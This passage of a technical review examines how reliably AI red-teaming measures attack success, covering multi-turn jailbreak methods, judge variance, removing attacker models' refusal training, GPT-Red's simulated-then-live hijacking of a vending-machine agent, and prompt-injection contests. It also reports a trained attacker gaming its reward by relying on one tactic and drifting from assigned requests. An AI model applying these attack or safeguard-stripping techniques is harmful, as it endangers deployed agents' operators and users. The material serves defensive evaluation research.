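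Testers who use commercial models can't remove all the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, even though this makes the software pick the most likely word every time. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time.

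An attacker model's results can vary widely between runs even when the target always behaves the same way. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Galip T. (2026) had four models attack the same deliberately insecure server 100 times each, with identical instructions. The server was ordinary software, so it added no randomness. GPT-4o-mini fully broke in on 56 of its 100 runs. A tester who ran it only once would have had a 44% chance of seeing it fall short, and could have wrongly concluded that it wasn't able to fully break in.

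In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 broke in on all 61 runs that finished, and an overload at Anthropic cut the other 39 short. The 61% success rate therefore mostly reflects how busy Anthropic's servers were.

Static tests are noisy too, and much of the noise comes from the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined ratings from a panel of judge models on AILuminate, a static safety benchmark, and attributed 73% of the variance to terms involving the judge. Interactive tests also have this source of variation, and the attacker adds another.

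### Running the same test again

The simplest check is to repeat a single attack word for word. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. The attacker wrote 384 different attacks, and the researchers sent each one 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Many of the attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often.

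In the long run, trying each attack once gives the same average success rate as trying each one many times. But a single try tells us much less about any particular attack. If an attack works 10% of the time, a single try will usually make it look ineffective, though occasionally it will succeed and the attack will look effective.

Freenor and colleagues also tested whether the extra information from repeating attacks was useful. They picked pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates, and had a model use the contrast to improve the attacker's instructions. This improved the attacker more than using pairs in which one attack had succeeded once and the other had failed once. This is decent evidence that repetition reveals real differences between attacks, although one model played every role. However, each of the 19,200 queries used for repetition could have tested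 a new attack instead.

Scores vary more when the whole search is repeated. Monteuuis and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N against five open models, with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts a sequence of random draws). Changing the seed moved most scores by up to 20 percentage points, and one by 50. These changes are large, but the comparison used only ten prompts, so each prompt counted for ten points. The methods ranked in the same order across seeds.

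The results Monteuuis and colleagues report on the judge are more useful. With the judge's temperature at zero, repeated verdicts never changed. With it at 1, Crescendo's attack success rate fell from 86% to 32% when they counted an attack only if the judge called it harmful ten times in a row. The drop shows that the judge was inconsistent, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that scores based on a single verdict are inflated. A judge that correctly flags a harmful reply 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so the rule throws out real successes along with false ones. Setting the temperature to zero is an easy improvement, although a consistent judge can still be wrong.

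In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many reruns are enough for SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model probes another over several turns and a third grades the conversation from 0 to 100. They ran every combination of models ten times and compared smaller sets of runs with the ten-run average. For safe targets, the score from a single run typically differed from that average by 8.3 points, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9. They conclude that ten runs stabilise the score to within about one point.

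The 8.3-point gap between a single run and the ten-run average is informative, but the 0.9-point gap between the nine-run and ten-run averages is small mostly because they share nine runs. Leaving out one run moves the average by exactly one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9. Compared with a fresh set of runs, a ten-run average would typically be off by closer to 3 points. This is still adequate for many of Gautam and colleagues' comparisons, which involve gaps of 5 to 20 points.

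Results for individual categories are less reproducible than the overall score. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, ran the same 60 cases three times on one agent. The overall conclusions were reasonably consistent, but only 16 of the 30 categories had the same number of successful attacks in all three runs. Such variation is expected with an average of two cases per category, so a reported decline in a model's resistance to one type of attack may reflect a different outcome in a single case.

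### Why published scores disagree

Laboratories that use an attack with the same name rarely run the same test. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) looked for noise and bias at each stage of the evaluation process, from the choice of goals to the judge's verdict.

The most obvious problem is often the small number of goals, which in many studies is between 40 and 159. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 goals, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%, even if the target always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Researchers also choose different subsets of the same benchmark, often without documenting how, so a later group has to rerun every earlier method to make a fair comparison.

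Small details of implementation can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the string-searching attack, against one version of Llama 3.1 under several reasonable configurations. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on choices such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Removing the standing instructions reduced it to 47%. GCG is probably more sensitive to formatting than an attacker that writes ordinary prose, so these numbers may not carry over to attacker models. But an attacker model also has its own template, standing instructions and numerical precision, which could affect its ASR.

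The choice of judge also affects the result. On more than five million replies, two popular judges gave ASRs that differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular target models. Beyer and colleagues recommend larger sets of goals, equal attack budgets, several judges and some manual checking. They also present the opposing case, which is that small tests use fewer resources and still reveal large effects, and that other branches of machine learning have advanced rapidly with flawed measures. That case seems right for research on new attacks, where somebody will soon try to build on a false result and fail, but it is less reassuring when a release decision depends on a difference of a few points.

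Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much of the disagreement disappears under common rules. They took Crescendo and four other methods of attack that work over several turns:

- Chain of Attack plans a sequence of prompts that move closer to the goal.
- Foot-in-the-Door builds on small concessions.
- ActorBreaker approaches the goal through people or things related to it.
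- XTeaming invents a persona and a plan for each conversation, and switches to another if it fails.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt each method from five interchangeable parts: the judge, the overall strategy, the component that writes prompts, the component that revises failed ones, and the component that decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, wrote the attacks for every method, and GPT-4o was the judge. The goals were 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench.

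The first comparison varied the budget. In the generous setting, each method ran roughly as designed, with up to 50 exchanges per goal. In the limited setting, every method had at most 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, and couldn't restart. Across four targets, moving from the generous to the limited setting lowered ActorBreaker's score by 20 to 36 points, XTeaming's by 16 to 31, and Chain of Attack's by 12 to 35. Foot-in-the-Door's score never fell by more than 7.5 points, and Crescendo's hardly changed.

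Next they had three judges score the results from the generous setting and counted only the successes that all three confirmed. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, and Chain of Attack's fell from 92.5% to 49.1%. Crescendo's fell by less than 10 percentage points against every target. In the limited setting, Chain of Attack's judge gave Foot-in-the-Door less than half the score that Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did.

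Applying the limited budget and the three-judge rule together reorders the methods:

| Method | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, common rules | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
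| XTeaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

Against GPT-5, Crescendo rises from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door falls from second place to last. Someone who picked the attacker with the highest score in the five original papers would probably have picked the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between methods, with GPT-4o as the target. Starting from Crescendo, they replaced the prompt writer, then the reviser, then the controller, and kept the best version at each stage. Replacing Crescendo's prompt writer with one from any other method reduced the ASR substantially, while replacing the other two parts had moderate effects. They then combined Crescendo's prompt writer with XTeaming's reviser and controller and called the result CrescendoX. It outperformed both original methods on 19 of 21 targets, but plain Crescendo did better on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude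 Haiku 4.5.

The three judges are all GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes. Making the parts interchangeable also meant simplifying some of them, so a part that did badly in the swap might have done better in its original form.

The main tables also give one figure per method and target, with no error bars. With a smaller budget, Crescendo's ASR against GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, a difference of eight goals. A smaller budget shouldn't make an attacker stronger, so at least part of this increase is probably luck. Differences of that size elsewhere deserve little weight, but luck can't plausibly explain a fall from 86.8% to 17.6%.

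### One attacker or several

All MT-JailBench comparisons use Qwen-2.5-32B as the attacker. Every score could change if another model wrote the prompts, and rerunning the comparisons with Qwen wouldn't reveal this.

Suppose a tester uses A attacker models, runs the test R times with each, and averages the scores. If the sources of error are independent, the variance of the average is roughly

Var = σ²(attacker)/A + σ²(run)/(A·R) + σ²(goals).

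Here σ(attacker) is the standard deviation of the long-run score across attacker models, σ(run) is the standard deviation between repeated runs with the same attacker, and σ(goals) is the error due to which goals were sampled. The square root of the total is the typical error of the average.

In an invented example, the attacker contributes 8 points of error, the run 3 and the goals 4. With one attacker and one run, the total error is √(64 + 9 + 16), or 9.4 points. Ten runs with the same attacker reduce it only to 9.0. Four attackers with one run each reduce it to 5.9, with less than half as many runs.

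The ten runs can also give false confidence. Their scores would scatter by only about 3 points, so the tester could calculate a standard error of less than one point for an average that is typically off by nine. That standard error would be correct for this attacker's average score on these goals, but it would badly understate the uncertainty about how the target fares against attackers in general.

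The formula treats the attackers as a random sample of those that matter, which they seldom are. Four attackers that rely on the same tricks provide less information than four that use different ones. An average is also the wrong summary for someone concerned mainly with the strongest attacker.

Real data suggest that the choice of attacker explains much of the variance. Gautam and colleagues varied the target, attacker and judge models in SimpleAudit and estimated the share of variance each explained after setting aside what the other two explained. The shares were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the attacker and 0.25 for the judge. When they added GPT-5 as a possible attacker and judge, the attacker's share rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18.

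When a tester compares two targets, the judge's effect largely cancels out, according to Gautam and colleagues, because a harsh judge tends to be harsh on both. The attacker's effect doesn't cancel out, and with GPT-5 as the attacker, the differences between safe targets almost vanished. A comparison between two models therefore applies to the attacker used, and another attacker could change the result.

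Some attacker errors can make the target model look safer than it is. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of ten-turn attacks, used an attacker model fine-tuned on single-turn examples. The attacker drifted away from its goal as conversations went on, and it sometimes refused to attack. Three of the ten possible attack turns against Gemini were lost to these refusals, which made Gemini look more resistant. An attacker that consistently refuses certain goals will produce repeatable scores on them, but those scores won't measure the target's resistance.

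Adding attackers can't reduce the error below the goals term. In the invented example, that limit is 4 points, and only more goals would lower it. An error of 4 points is about what 100 goals give when a perfectly consistent target fails on 20% of them. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which GPT-5.4 tries to con AI agents out of money and personal data, reports ASRs of 16.9% for GPT-6 and 18.1% for GPT-5.4 on its Chinese tasks. There are 160 of those tasks, so GPT-6 ranks first by a difference of two tasks.

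### When the models have changed or gone

In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls after the Commerce Department reviewed its national security concerns. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access began to return on July 1. While the models were unavailable, outside researchers could not check earlier results on either of them.

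That interruption was short and public, but model retirements are permanent and updates can go unannounced. A developer may change the model behind a name, the filters around it or its standing instructions, and any of these changes can raise or lower an ASR. If a second test gives a lower score, an outsider often can't tell whether the target improved, the attacker got worse or the sampled outputs happened to differ.

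Losing the attacker is worse than losing a target, because nobody can run the attacker against new targets, so its scores can't be compared with later ones. A lost target's old score still remains as a historical record. An unannounced update to a commercial attacker causes a similar problem. If its developer trains it to refuse more requests for attacks, every target will appear to become safer.

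AI4I's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 shows why it helps if an attacker stays available. The comparison used a different Qwen attacker for each model. Both attackers are open models, so anyone with a saved copy of the newer one can still run it against Fable 5, as long as Anthropic keeps Fable 5 available.

### What testers can do about it

The most repeatable option is to save the attacks and replay them, but this makes the test static, so the attacks no longer adapt to the target. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which attacks agents connected to business software, gives its attacker up to five attempts per scenario. Adapting to the target's behaviour added 8.3 points to the ASR over a static version. Nearly two thirds of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt, before the attacker had a response to adapt to. On Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, however, AI4I found that almost all jailbreaks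 came after a rewrite, so attacks written in advance would miss far more.

Replaying only the successful attacks can also make a target look safer when it hasn't changed. Suppose an attacker writes 100 attacks that each work 10% of the time and 10 that each work 90% of the time. The first run should record about 19 successes. If the tester replays those 19 against exactly the same target, only about 9 will work, because about 10 of them are attacks that work only 10% of the time. A developer who trained a new version between the two runs might wrongly conclude that the training had halved the ASR. To avoid this, the tester should replay each saved attack several times against both the old and new versions and compare the two replay scores.

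Open-weight attackers, which anyone can download and keep, allow the test to stay interactive. A tester can record the exact version, settings and seed, and run the same attacker years later. Gautam and colleagues designed SimpleAudit to run entirely on local machines, partly so that a public body could repeat an audit after each update. MT-JailBench allows this only in part, because its attacker is open but its judge is a commercial model. The drawback of a fixed attacker is that it represents real attackers less well as newer models appear, although it remains a consistent basis for comparing targets.

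Full logs are easy to keep and useful whichever attacker is used. *AdversaBench* (2026) publishes the history of each attack with the judges' verdicts and reasons, so others can redo its analysis without querying the judges again. Logs also allow a new judge to score old replies, as Erez and colleagues did when they compared Garak's judges with Grok-4.1, and they would expose truncated runs and attacker refusals like those described above. But while logs make the analysis reproducible, they don't make the attack any more reproducible, because they don't show what the attacker would have done if the target had replied differently.

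Using several attackers addresses the largest error in the invented example, but it is the most expensive remedy to maintain. A reasonable compromise is to keep one frozen open model for continuity, add the strongest attackers available, and report a separate score for each. When replacing one of these stronger attackers, the tester should run the old and new ones against the same target while both still work. If the new one scores 12 points higher, the tester has a rough idea of how much of the next increase comes from the attacker.

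## How the attacker's strength changes the score

A target can get a lower attack success rate (ASR) simply because it is more capable than the attacker. An attacker's strength, and therefore the score, also depends on whether it refuses to write attacks, how much practice it has had and what it can learn from each attempt, and general benchmarks don't measure these factors.

### The capability gap

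In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested over 600 pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets. They used 50 goals from HarmBench and four attack methods in which a model plays the part of a human red-teamer. A goal counted as achieved if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. Before testing, they removed the attackers' refusal training so that a low score would reflect a lack of skill rather than refusals.

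More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit stretches out differences near the top of the scale. An improvement from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the logit, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75, because the second improvement halves the number of wrong answers. They fitted a line to the results for each target, and the median fit was

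logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If a target scores 0.80 on MMLU-Pro and an attacker scores 0.62, their logits are 1.39 and 0.49, so the gap is −0.90. The right-hand side is then −2.34, which corresponds to an ASR of about 9%. If the attacker also scores 0.80, the gap is zero and the predicted ASR is about 31%. An attacker would need to score about 0.86 to succeed on half the goals against the same target.

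Each underlying score is imprecise. With 50 goals, an ASR of 31% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Fitting hundreds of pairs averages out much of that noise, but every pair was tested on the same 50 goals, so anything unusual about those goals would affect the whole fit. The constant of −0.79 is also specific to a budget of up to 25 attempts and would be different for a test that allowed one attempt or 500.

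An earlier version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The revised title replaces "laws" with "trends", which seems more accurate because the result is a median of many lines, and some of them lie far from it.

### Targets that don't fit the trend

The clearest outliers were Meta's early Llama models, which were harder to jailbreak than their general ability would suggest. This is probably because of heavy safety training, which can make even a fairly weak model refuse often. Such training lowers the constant in the formula, so two targets with the same MMLU-Pro score can have very different ASRs against the same attacker.

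An experiment on newer models shows how much safety training alone can change the score. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave extra safety training to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. PAIR's success rate against it fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The model's score on an instruction-following test barely changed, from 36.9% to 38.1%, so a change in the capability gap probably doesn't explain the drop.

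The same study gives a small check on the effect of ability. Liu and colleagues ran XTeaming, with GPT-4o planning the attacks and Qwen2.5-32B carrying them out, against three sizes of Qwen2.5 before the extra training. It succeeded on 88% of the 50 goals against each of the 3B and 7B models and 76% against the 14B model. The lower score against the 14B model fits the trend, but the difference is only six goals and could be luck. The 3B and 7B models had identical scores even though they differed greatly in how well they followed instructions.

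MMLU-Pro is also an odd measure of an attacker's strength, because jailbreaking a model doesn't usually involve skills like answering chemistry questions. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with scores on the benchmark's social science questions, which might mean that understanding people helps a model persuade. But models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, so this is weak evidence about which skill matters.

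The calculated gap between attacker and target becomes less reliable as models approach a perfect benchmark score. If the attacker scores 0.91 and the target scores 0.89, the predicted attack success rate is 40%, compared with 31% if both score 0.89. A few mislabelled questions or different prompt formatting could change a benchmark score by two points. For the strongest current models, the gap may therefore be mostly noise.

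### Attackers that refuse

The formula describes attackers that try to follow the tester's instructions. Off-the-shelf models may not try, because writing a jailbreak is similar to what their developers train them to refuse.

Suppose the attacker and target both score 0.80, but the attacker refuses to work on 40% of the goals. If those goals are as easy to achieve as the rest, the ASR falls from 31% to 19%. The formula predicts about the same ASR for an attacker that scores 0.73 and never refuses. The ASR counts both refusals and failed attacks as failures, though a reader could tell them apart in the log.

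An attacker model will probably also refuse severe goals, such as eliciting instructions for a weapon, more often than mild ones, such as eliciting an insult, so the test is weakest on the goals that matter most. Leaving out the refused goals doesn't solve this, because the remaining goals are milder. A better option is to rerun the refused goals with a different attacker and publish the number of refusals next to the attack success rate.

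Testers can instead remove the attacker's tendency to refuse, as Panfilov and colleagues did, but this works imperfectly and may reduce the attacker's ability. Liu and colleagues tested an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, modified to stop it from refusing. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, it gave safe replies 12% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary version. On the harmful requests in another test, XSTest, it still gave safe replies 29% of the time. These figures are for answering harmful requests, and a model's willingness to write attacks could be higher or lower. The modified model's win rate against GPT-4o in instruction-following was 19.7%, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary version. This suggests that testers should measure an attacker's ability after the modification, since a score from the original model may be too high.

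Outsiders usually can't modify a closed commercial model in this way, but OpenAI can modify its own. Wallace and colleagues used an internal OpenAI "helpful-only" model, without the usual training to refuse, as the attacker in some of their experiments. An independent tester often has to choose between a strong commercial attacker that may refuse and a more obedient open one that may be weaker. Either choice tends to lower the ASR, so an outside test can make a target look safer than the developer's own test, even when the outside tester is more sceptical.

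### Attackers with practice

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, is an example of strength that a general benchmark would miss. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and gave it a large amount of further training as an attacker, so a formula based on general ability would predict similar scores for the two models.

Wallace and colleagues compared the two attackers in scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, which differed from GPT-Red's training scenarios. The target was GPT-5.1, and both attackers had a tool for testing attacks on it. GPT-Red had the higher ASR at the same number of tool calls. A difference in general ability can't plausibly explain this, because both attackers started as the same model.

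Training an attacker can take little compute. Liu and colleagues trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and an average run took two to four hours on four high-end GPUs. A tester therefore can't assume that people without access to a leading model are weak attackers.

Training can make an attacker strong in only a narrow way, though. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a target that never changed. The attacker kept a high success rate, but 86.3% of its attacks came to rely on a single tactic, much like the "invisible" attacker of 2022. It was supposed to keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless when it rewrote them, but it did so much less often as training went on. Some of its apparent successes were therefore on requests other than the ones it had been given. When the target was trained alongside the attacker and kept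 adapting, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks.

Wallace and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Attackers trained against a target that did not adapt did better mainly against that target, and worse against others. A high score against a practice target is therefore weak evidence of an attacker's general strength. Testers who use a trained attacker to compare several targets need to know which ones it practised on, because it will score unusually high against those.

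### Attempts, feedback and rehearsal

Two attackers can make the same number of attempts but learn very different amounts from them. Wallace and colleagues tested this by using the same helpful-only attacker model in two conditions, with direct prompt injections against a target from the GPT-5 series. The attacker made either N independent attempts or N attempts in sequence, where it could see the result of each one. More attempts raised the ASR in both conditions, but the sequential attacker did better with the same number of queries, and its advantage was larger at high query counts.

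Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. In one of OpenAI's test environments, GPT-Red learned to find a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly dividing the possibilities into groups and ruling some out. If every reply rules out half of the remaining PINs, 14 queries are enough to identify one out of 10,000. Independent random guesses would take 10,000 attempts on average. Most forbidden behaviours can't be elicited by this kind of elimination, so feedback will usually help less.

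The kind of feedback the attacker gets also affects the score. GPT-Red's tool can return a full record of what the target did, the probabilities the target assigned to its words, and comments from judge models. A customer who attacks the shop assistant sees only its replies. If a tester reports a limit of 50 queries without describing the feedback, readers can't tell which of these situations the ASR represents.

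Attackers may also use different amounts of the same budget. GPT-Red tended to call its tool more often than GPT-5.5 did. It still scored higher at equal numbers of calls, so the extra calls don't explain the whole difference. But when a test sets only an upper limit, part of an attacker's higher score may come from using more of its budget. The average number of queries each attacker used is easy to report and would show how much of the budget it used.

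A limit on attempts against the live system may not limit the attacker much if it can practise in a simulation. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and tried many messages in a simulation before attacking the real agent. It achieved all three of its objectives: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

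The operator of such a machine might block any customer after three suspicious messages and rely on a low ASR at three attempts. That figure would understate the risk if attackers can practice on a copy of the agent, for instance because it runs on a model that anyone can download or rent. The relevant number is then the total attempts an attacker can make anywhere, adjusted for how closely the copy resembles the real system.

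A tester can roughly estimate how many extra attempts would make up for a weaker attacker, but the estimate depends on the exponent *a* in Feng and colleagues' forecasting formula for independent attempts, and the tester can't know its value in advance. Suppose the attacker from the first example, which scores 0.62, has succeeded on 9% of goals after 25 attempts. If *a* is 0.4, it would reach the stronger attacker's score of 31% after 50 attempts in total. If *a* is 0.1, it would need 400.

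### What happens when the attacker stays the same

A benchmark with a fixed attacker is convenient because every new target faces the same opponent, but targets become more capable each year while the attacker doesn't. The table below uses the median fit to predict the ASR for three hypothetical generations of models, with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.87.

| Attacker | First target (0.70) | Second target (0.80) | Third target (0.87) |
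|---|---|---|---|
| First generation (0.70) | 31% | 15% | 7% |
| Second generation (0.80) | 54% | 31% | 16% |
| Third generation (0.87) | 74% | 53% | 31% |

On a benchmark that kept the first attacker, the ASR would fall from 31% to 7%. A developer could present this as a steady improvement in safety, although the targets in this example differ only in general ability. If the tester instead used an attacker from the same generation as each target, the ASR would stay at 31%.

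The third target is much harder to break with the first attacker, so the fall to 7% isn't an error. But the target may be no safer in use, because the people who attack it can also get newer models.

The first column shows the reverse problem. If a company deployed the first target after a test with an ASR of 31% and never changed it, the ASR would be 74% two generations later. Panfilov and colleagues call on developers to re-test deployed systems as stronger open models appear. They also expect human red-teamers to have more trouble as targets improve, since people's abilities stay roughly fixed.

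The table assumes that a line fitted to one target also holds for others, which the data support less well than the basic trend. Panfilov and colleagues fitted each line to different attackers against a single target, but reading across a row means moving between targets, and the early Llama models show that targets can have quite different lines. New targets may have better safety training, which would lower their ASRs further, or new capabilities such as web browsing, which would give attackers more to exploit. The table therefore illustrates how much general ability could change the score by itself and isn't a forecast for any particular model.

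OpenAI ran GPT-Red against each of its main models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, in the scenarios from the prompt injection competition. The ASR fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The formula can be used to check whether the ASR fell simply because the targets became more capable relative to the attacker. By the median fit, an ASR of 4% requires a gap of about −1.4. If the attacker scored 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, the target would have to score about 0.96. That is an implausibly large lead for GPT-5.6 over an attacker built from GPT-5.5, its immediate predecessor. The formula is based on jailbreaks and on attackers without special training, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that most of the fall has another cause. One possible cause is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red.

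### Upgrading the attacker

The obvious remedy is to use a stronger attacker for each new generation of targets. This keeps the test relevant to current threats but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Suppose last year's attacker succeeded on 20% of goals against last year's target, and this year's attacker succeeds on 18% against this year's. The scores are similar, but the targets may differ greatly in resistance. If this year's attacker succeeds on 45% of goals against last year's target, this year's target is much more resistant to that attacker.

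Getting the missing figure takes one additional test per generation, as long as the old target is still available. A more ambitious tester could run every attacker against every target. Wallace and colleagues did something like this during training, using saved versions of their attacker and its target. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the target. That is useful to know before an upgrade, because an attacker that had only adapted to the latest target might have become worse against older ones.

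In some set-ups, the attacker model also rates the replies to guide the search, so a newer model may write better prompts and also choose better among them. It may also refuse the task more often. A tester can separate these effects by keeping the old model as the rater in one of two runs and counting refusals in both.

A stronger attacker isn't always better for ranking targets, as Gautam and colleagues found with GPT-5. If an attacker succeeds on 98% of goals against one target and 99% against another, both are vulnerable, but we can't reliably tell which is worse. A weaker attacker or a smaller budget could separate them, although the order might not hold against stronger attackers.

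Another approach is to keep the old attacker and correct for the capability gap. Suppose an attacker that scores 0.70 on MMLU-Pro succeeds on 8% of goals against a target that scores 0.80. The median fit predicts 15%, so the target did better than its general ability would suggest. With the slope held at 1.73, the same target would have an ASR of about 18% against an equally capable attacker, compared with the typical 31%. This adjusted figure is a fairer measure of safety training than the raw 8%, but it is uncertain because the slope varies between targets and MMLU-Pro scores become unreliable near the top. It can supplement the raw ASR, but testing with a stronger attacker is better when one is available.

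### Showing the whole curve

Testers can also report the ASR after each attempt up to the limit, instead of only at the limit. Readers can then look up the ASR for an attacker with ten attempts, for example, and compare tests with different limits over the range they share.

If the ASR is still climbing when the budget runs out, the final score depends mostly on where the tester stopped. Feng and colleagues' method can't safely extend the ASR curve past that point for a sequential attacker, because the attacker may suddenly discover a technique that works on many goals.

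A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have missed attacks that a stronger one would find. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten tasks, each requiring the attacker to make a coding agent leak data. The attackers could move between tasks and carry over what they had learned. Each attacker had three runs, and the researchers plotted its successes against the amount of text it had generated. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

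Ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the example shows that a curve can level off because the attacker has reached its limit, even though the target still has weaknesses that a different attacker can find. A tester with only GPT-5.5 would have seen the plateau and might reasonably have decided that a larger budget was pointless.

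## Model attackers compared with people and real adversaries

A developer who tests a target with an attacker model usually wants to know what people will be able to do to it. The attacker model's score could predict how often people will succeed, or at least rank several targets in the same order as people's results would. The evidence is better for the ranking than for the success rate. Almost all of it comes from contests, whose participants work under different conditions from criminals.

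### A crowd against an automated search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences work by adding instructions to the target, training it on known attacks, filtering its inputs, or relying on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their original evaluations, but automated attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, one of the defences, the ASR was 2% with static attacks and 96% with an adaptive one.

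Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack agents by planting text in material the agents would read. People succeeded on every scenario, while a static attack never succeeded.

On 29 scenarios, the researchers could compare the contestants with an automated search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote attacks based on earlier results. The search succeeded on 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. The contestants together succeeded on all 29 and generally needed fewer queries.

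In the 100% figure, a scenario counts as broken if any contestant broke it, and hundreds of contestants could attempt the same scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search. This is strong evidence that a crowd beats a single automated search, but weak evidence that a skilled individual does.

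Part of the crowd's advantage came from having more retries, since the search had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped the search significantly, because its results varied a lot between runs. Longer runs would probably have helped less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The search's task was easier in other respects. Contestants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, while the search received a filter's confidence score after each attempt. The contest also required the hijacked agent to finish the user's original task, which the search didn't require.

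### Two success rates for the same people

The contest also produced a much lower figure for human success. One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. When GPT-5 mini used this defence, only 0.2% to 0.3% of contestants' submissions succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Against the same model and defence, the automated search succeeded on 69% of a larger set of scenarios. The human figure is a share of submissions and the search figure is a share of scenarios, so dividing 69% by 0.3% doesn't show that the search was 230 times better than people, who also broke their scenario.

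Both figures are correct, but the ratio between them is meaningless because the human figure is a share of submissions, while the search's figure is a share of scenarios, each after up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues also warn that most submissions in an open contest may come from beginners or from people who send attacks in bulk.

Human scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the target. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time with no defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard, a filter meant to catch injected instructions. Adding a filter shouldn't make a model easier to attack, so it is more likely that different people attempted the two challenges, or that they had learned from one before trying the other. In human contests, as in tests that use commercial attacker models, the attacker can change between measurements, and nobody can save a copy of a human attacker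 to run again later.

### GPT-Red against another crowd

In July 2026, OpenAI published a comparison that seems to reverse the result. It used scenarios from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection challenge. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

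OpenAI built an internal replica of the contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI says in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. Wallace and colleagues instead describe the measure as an average attack success rate in the accompanying paper.

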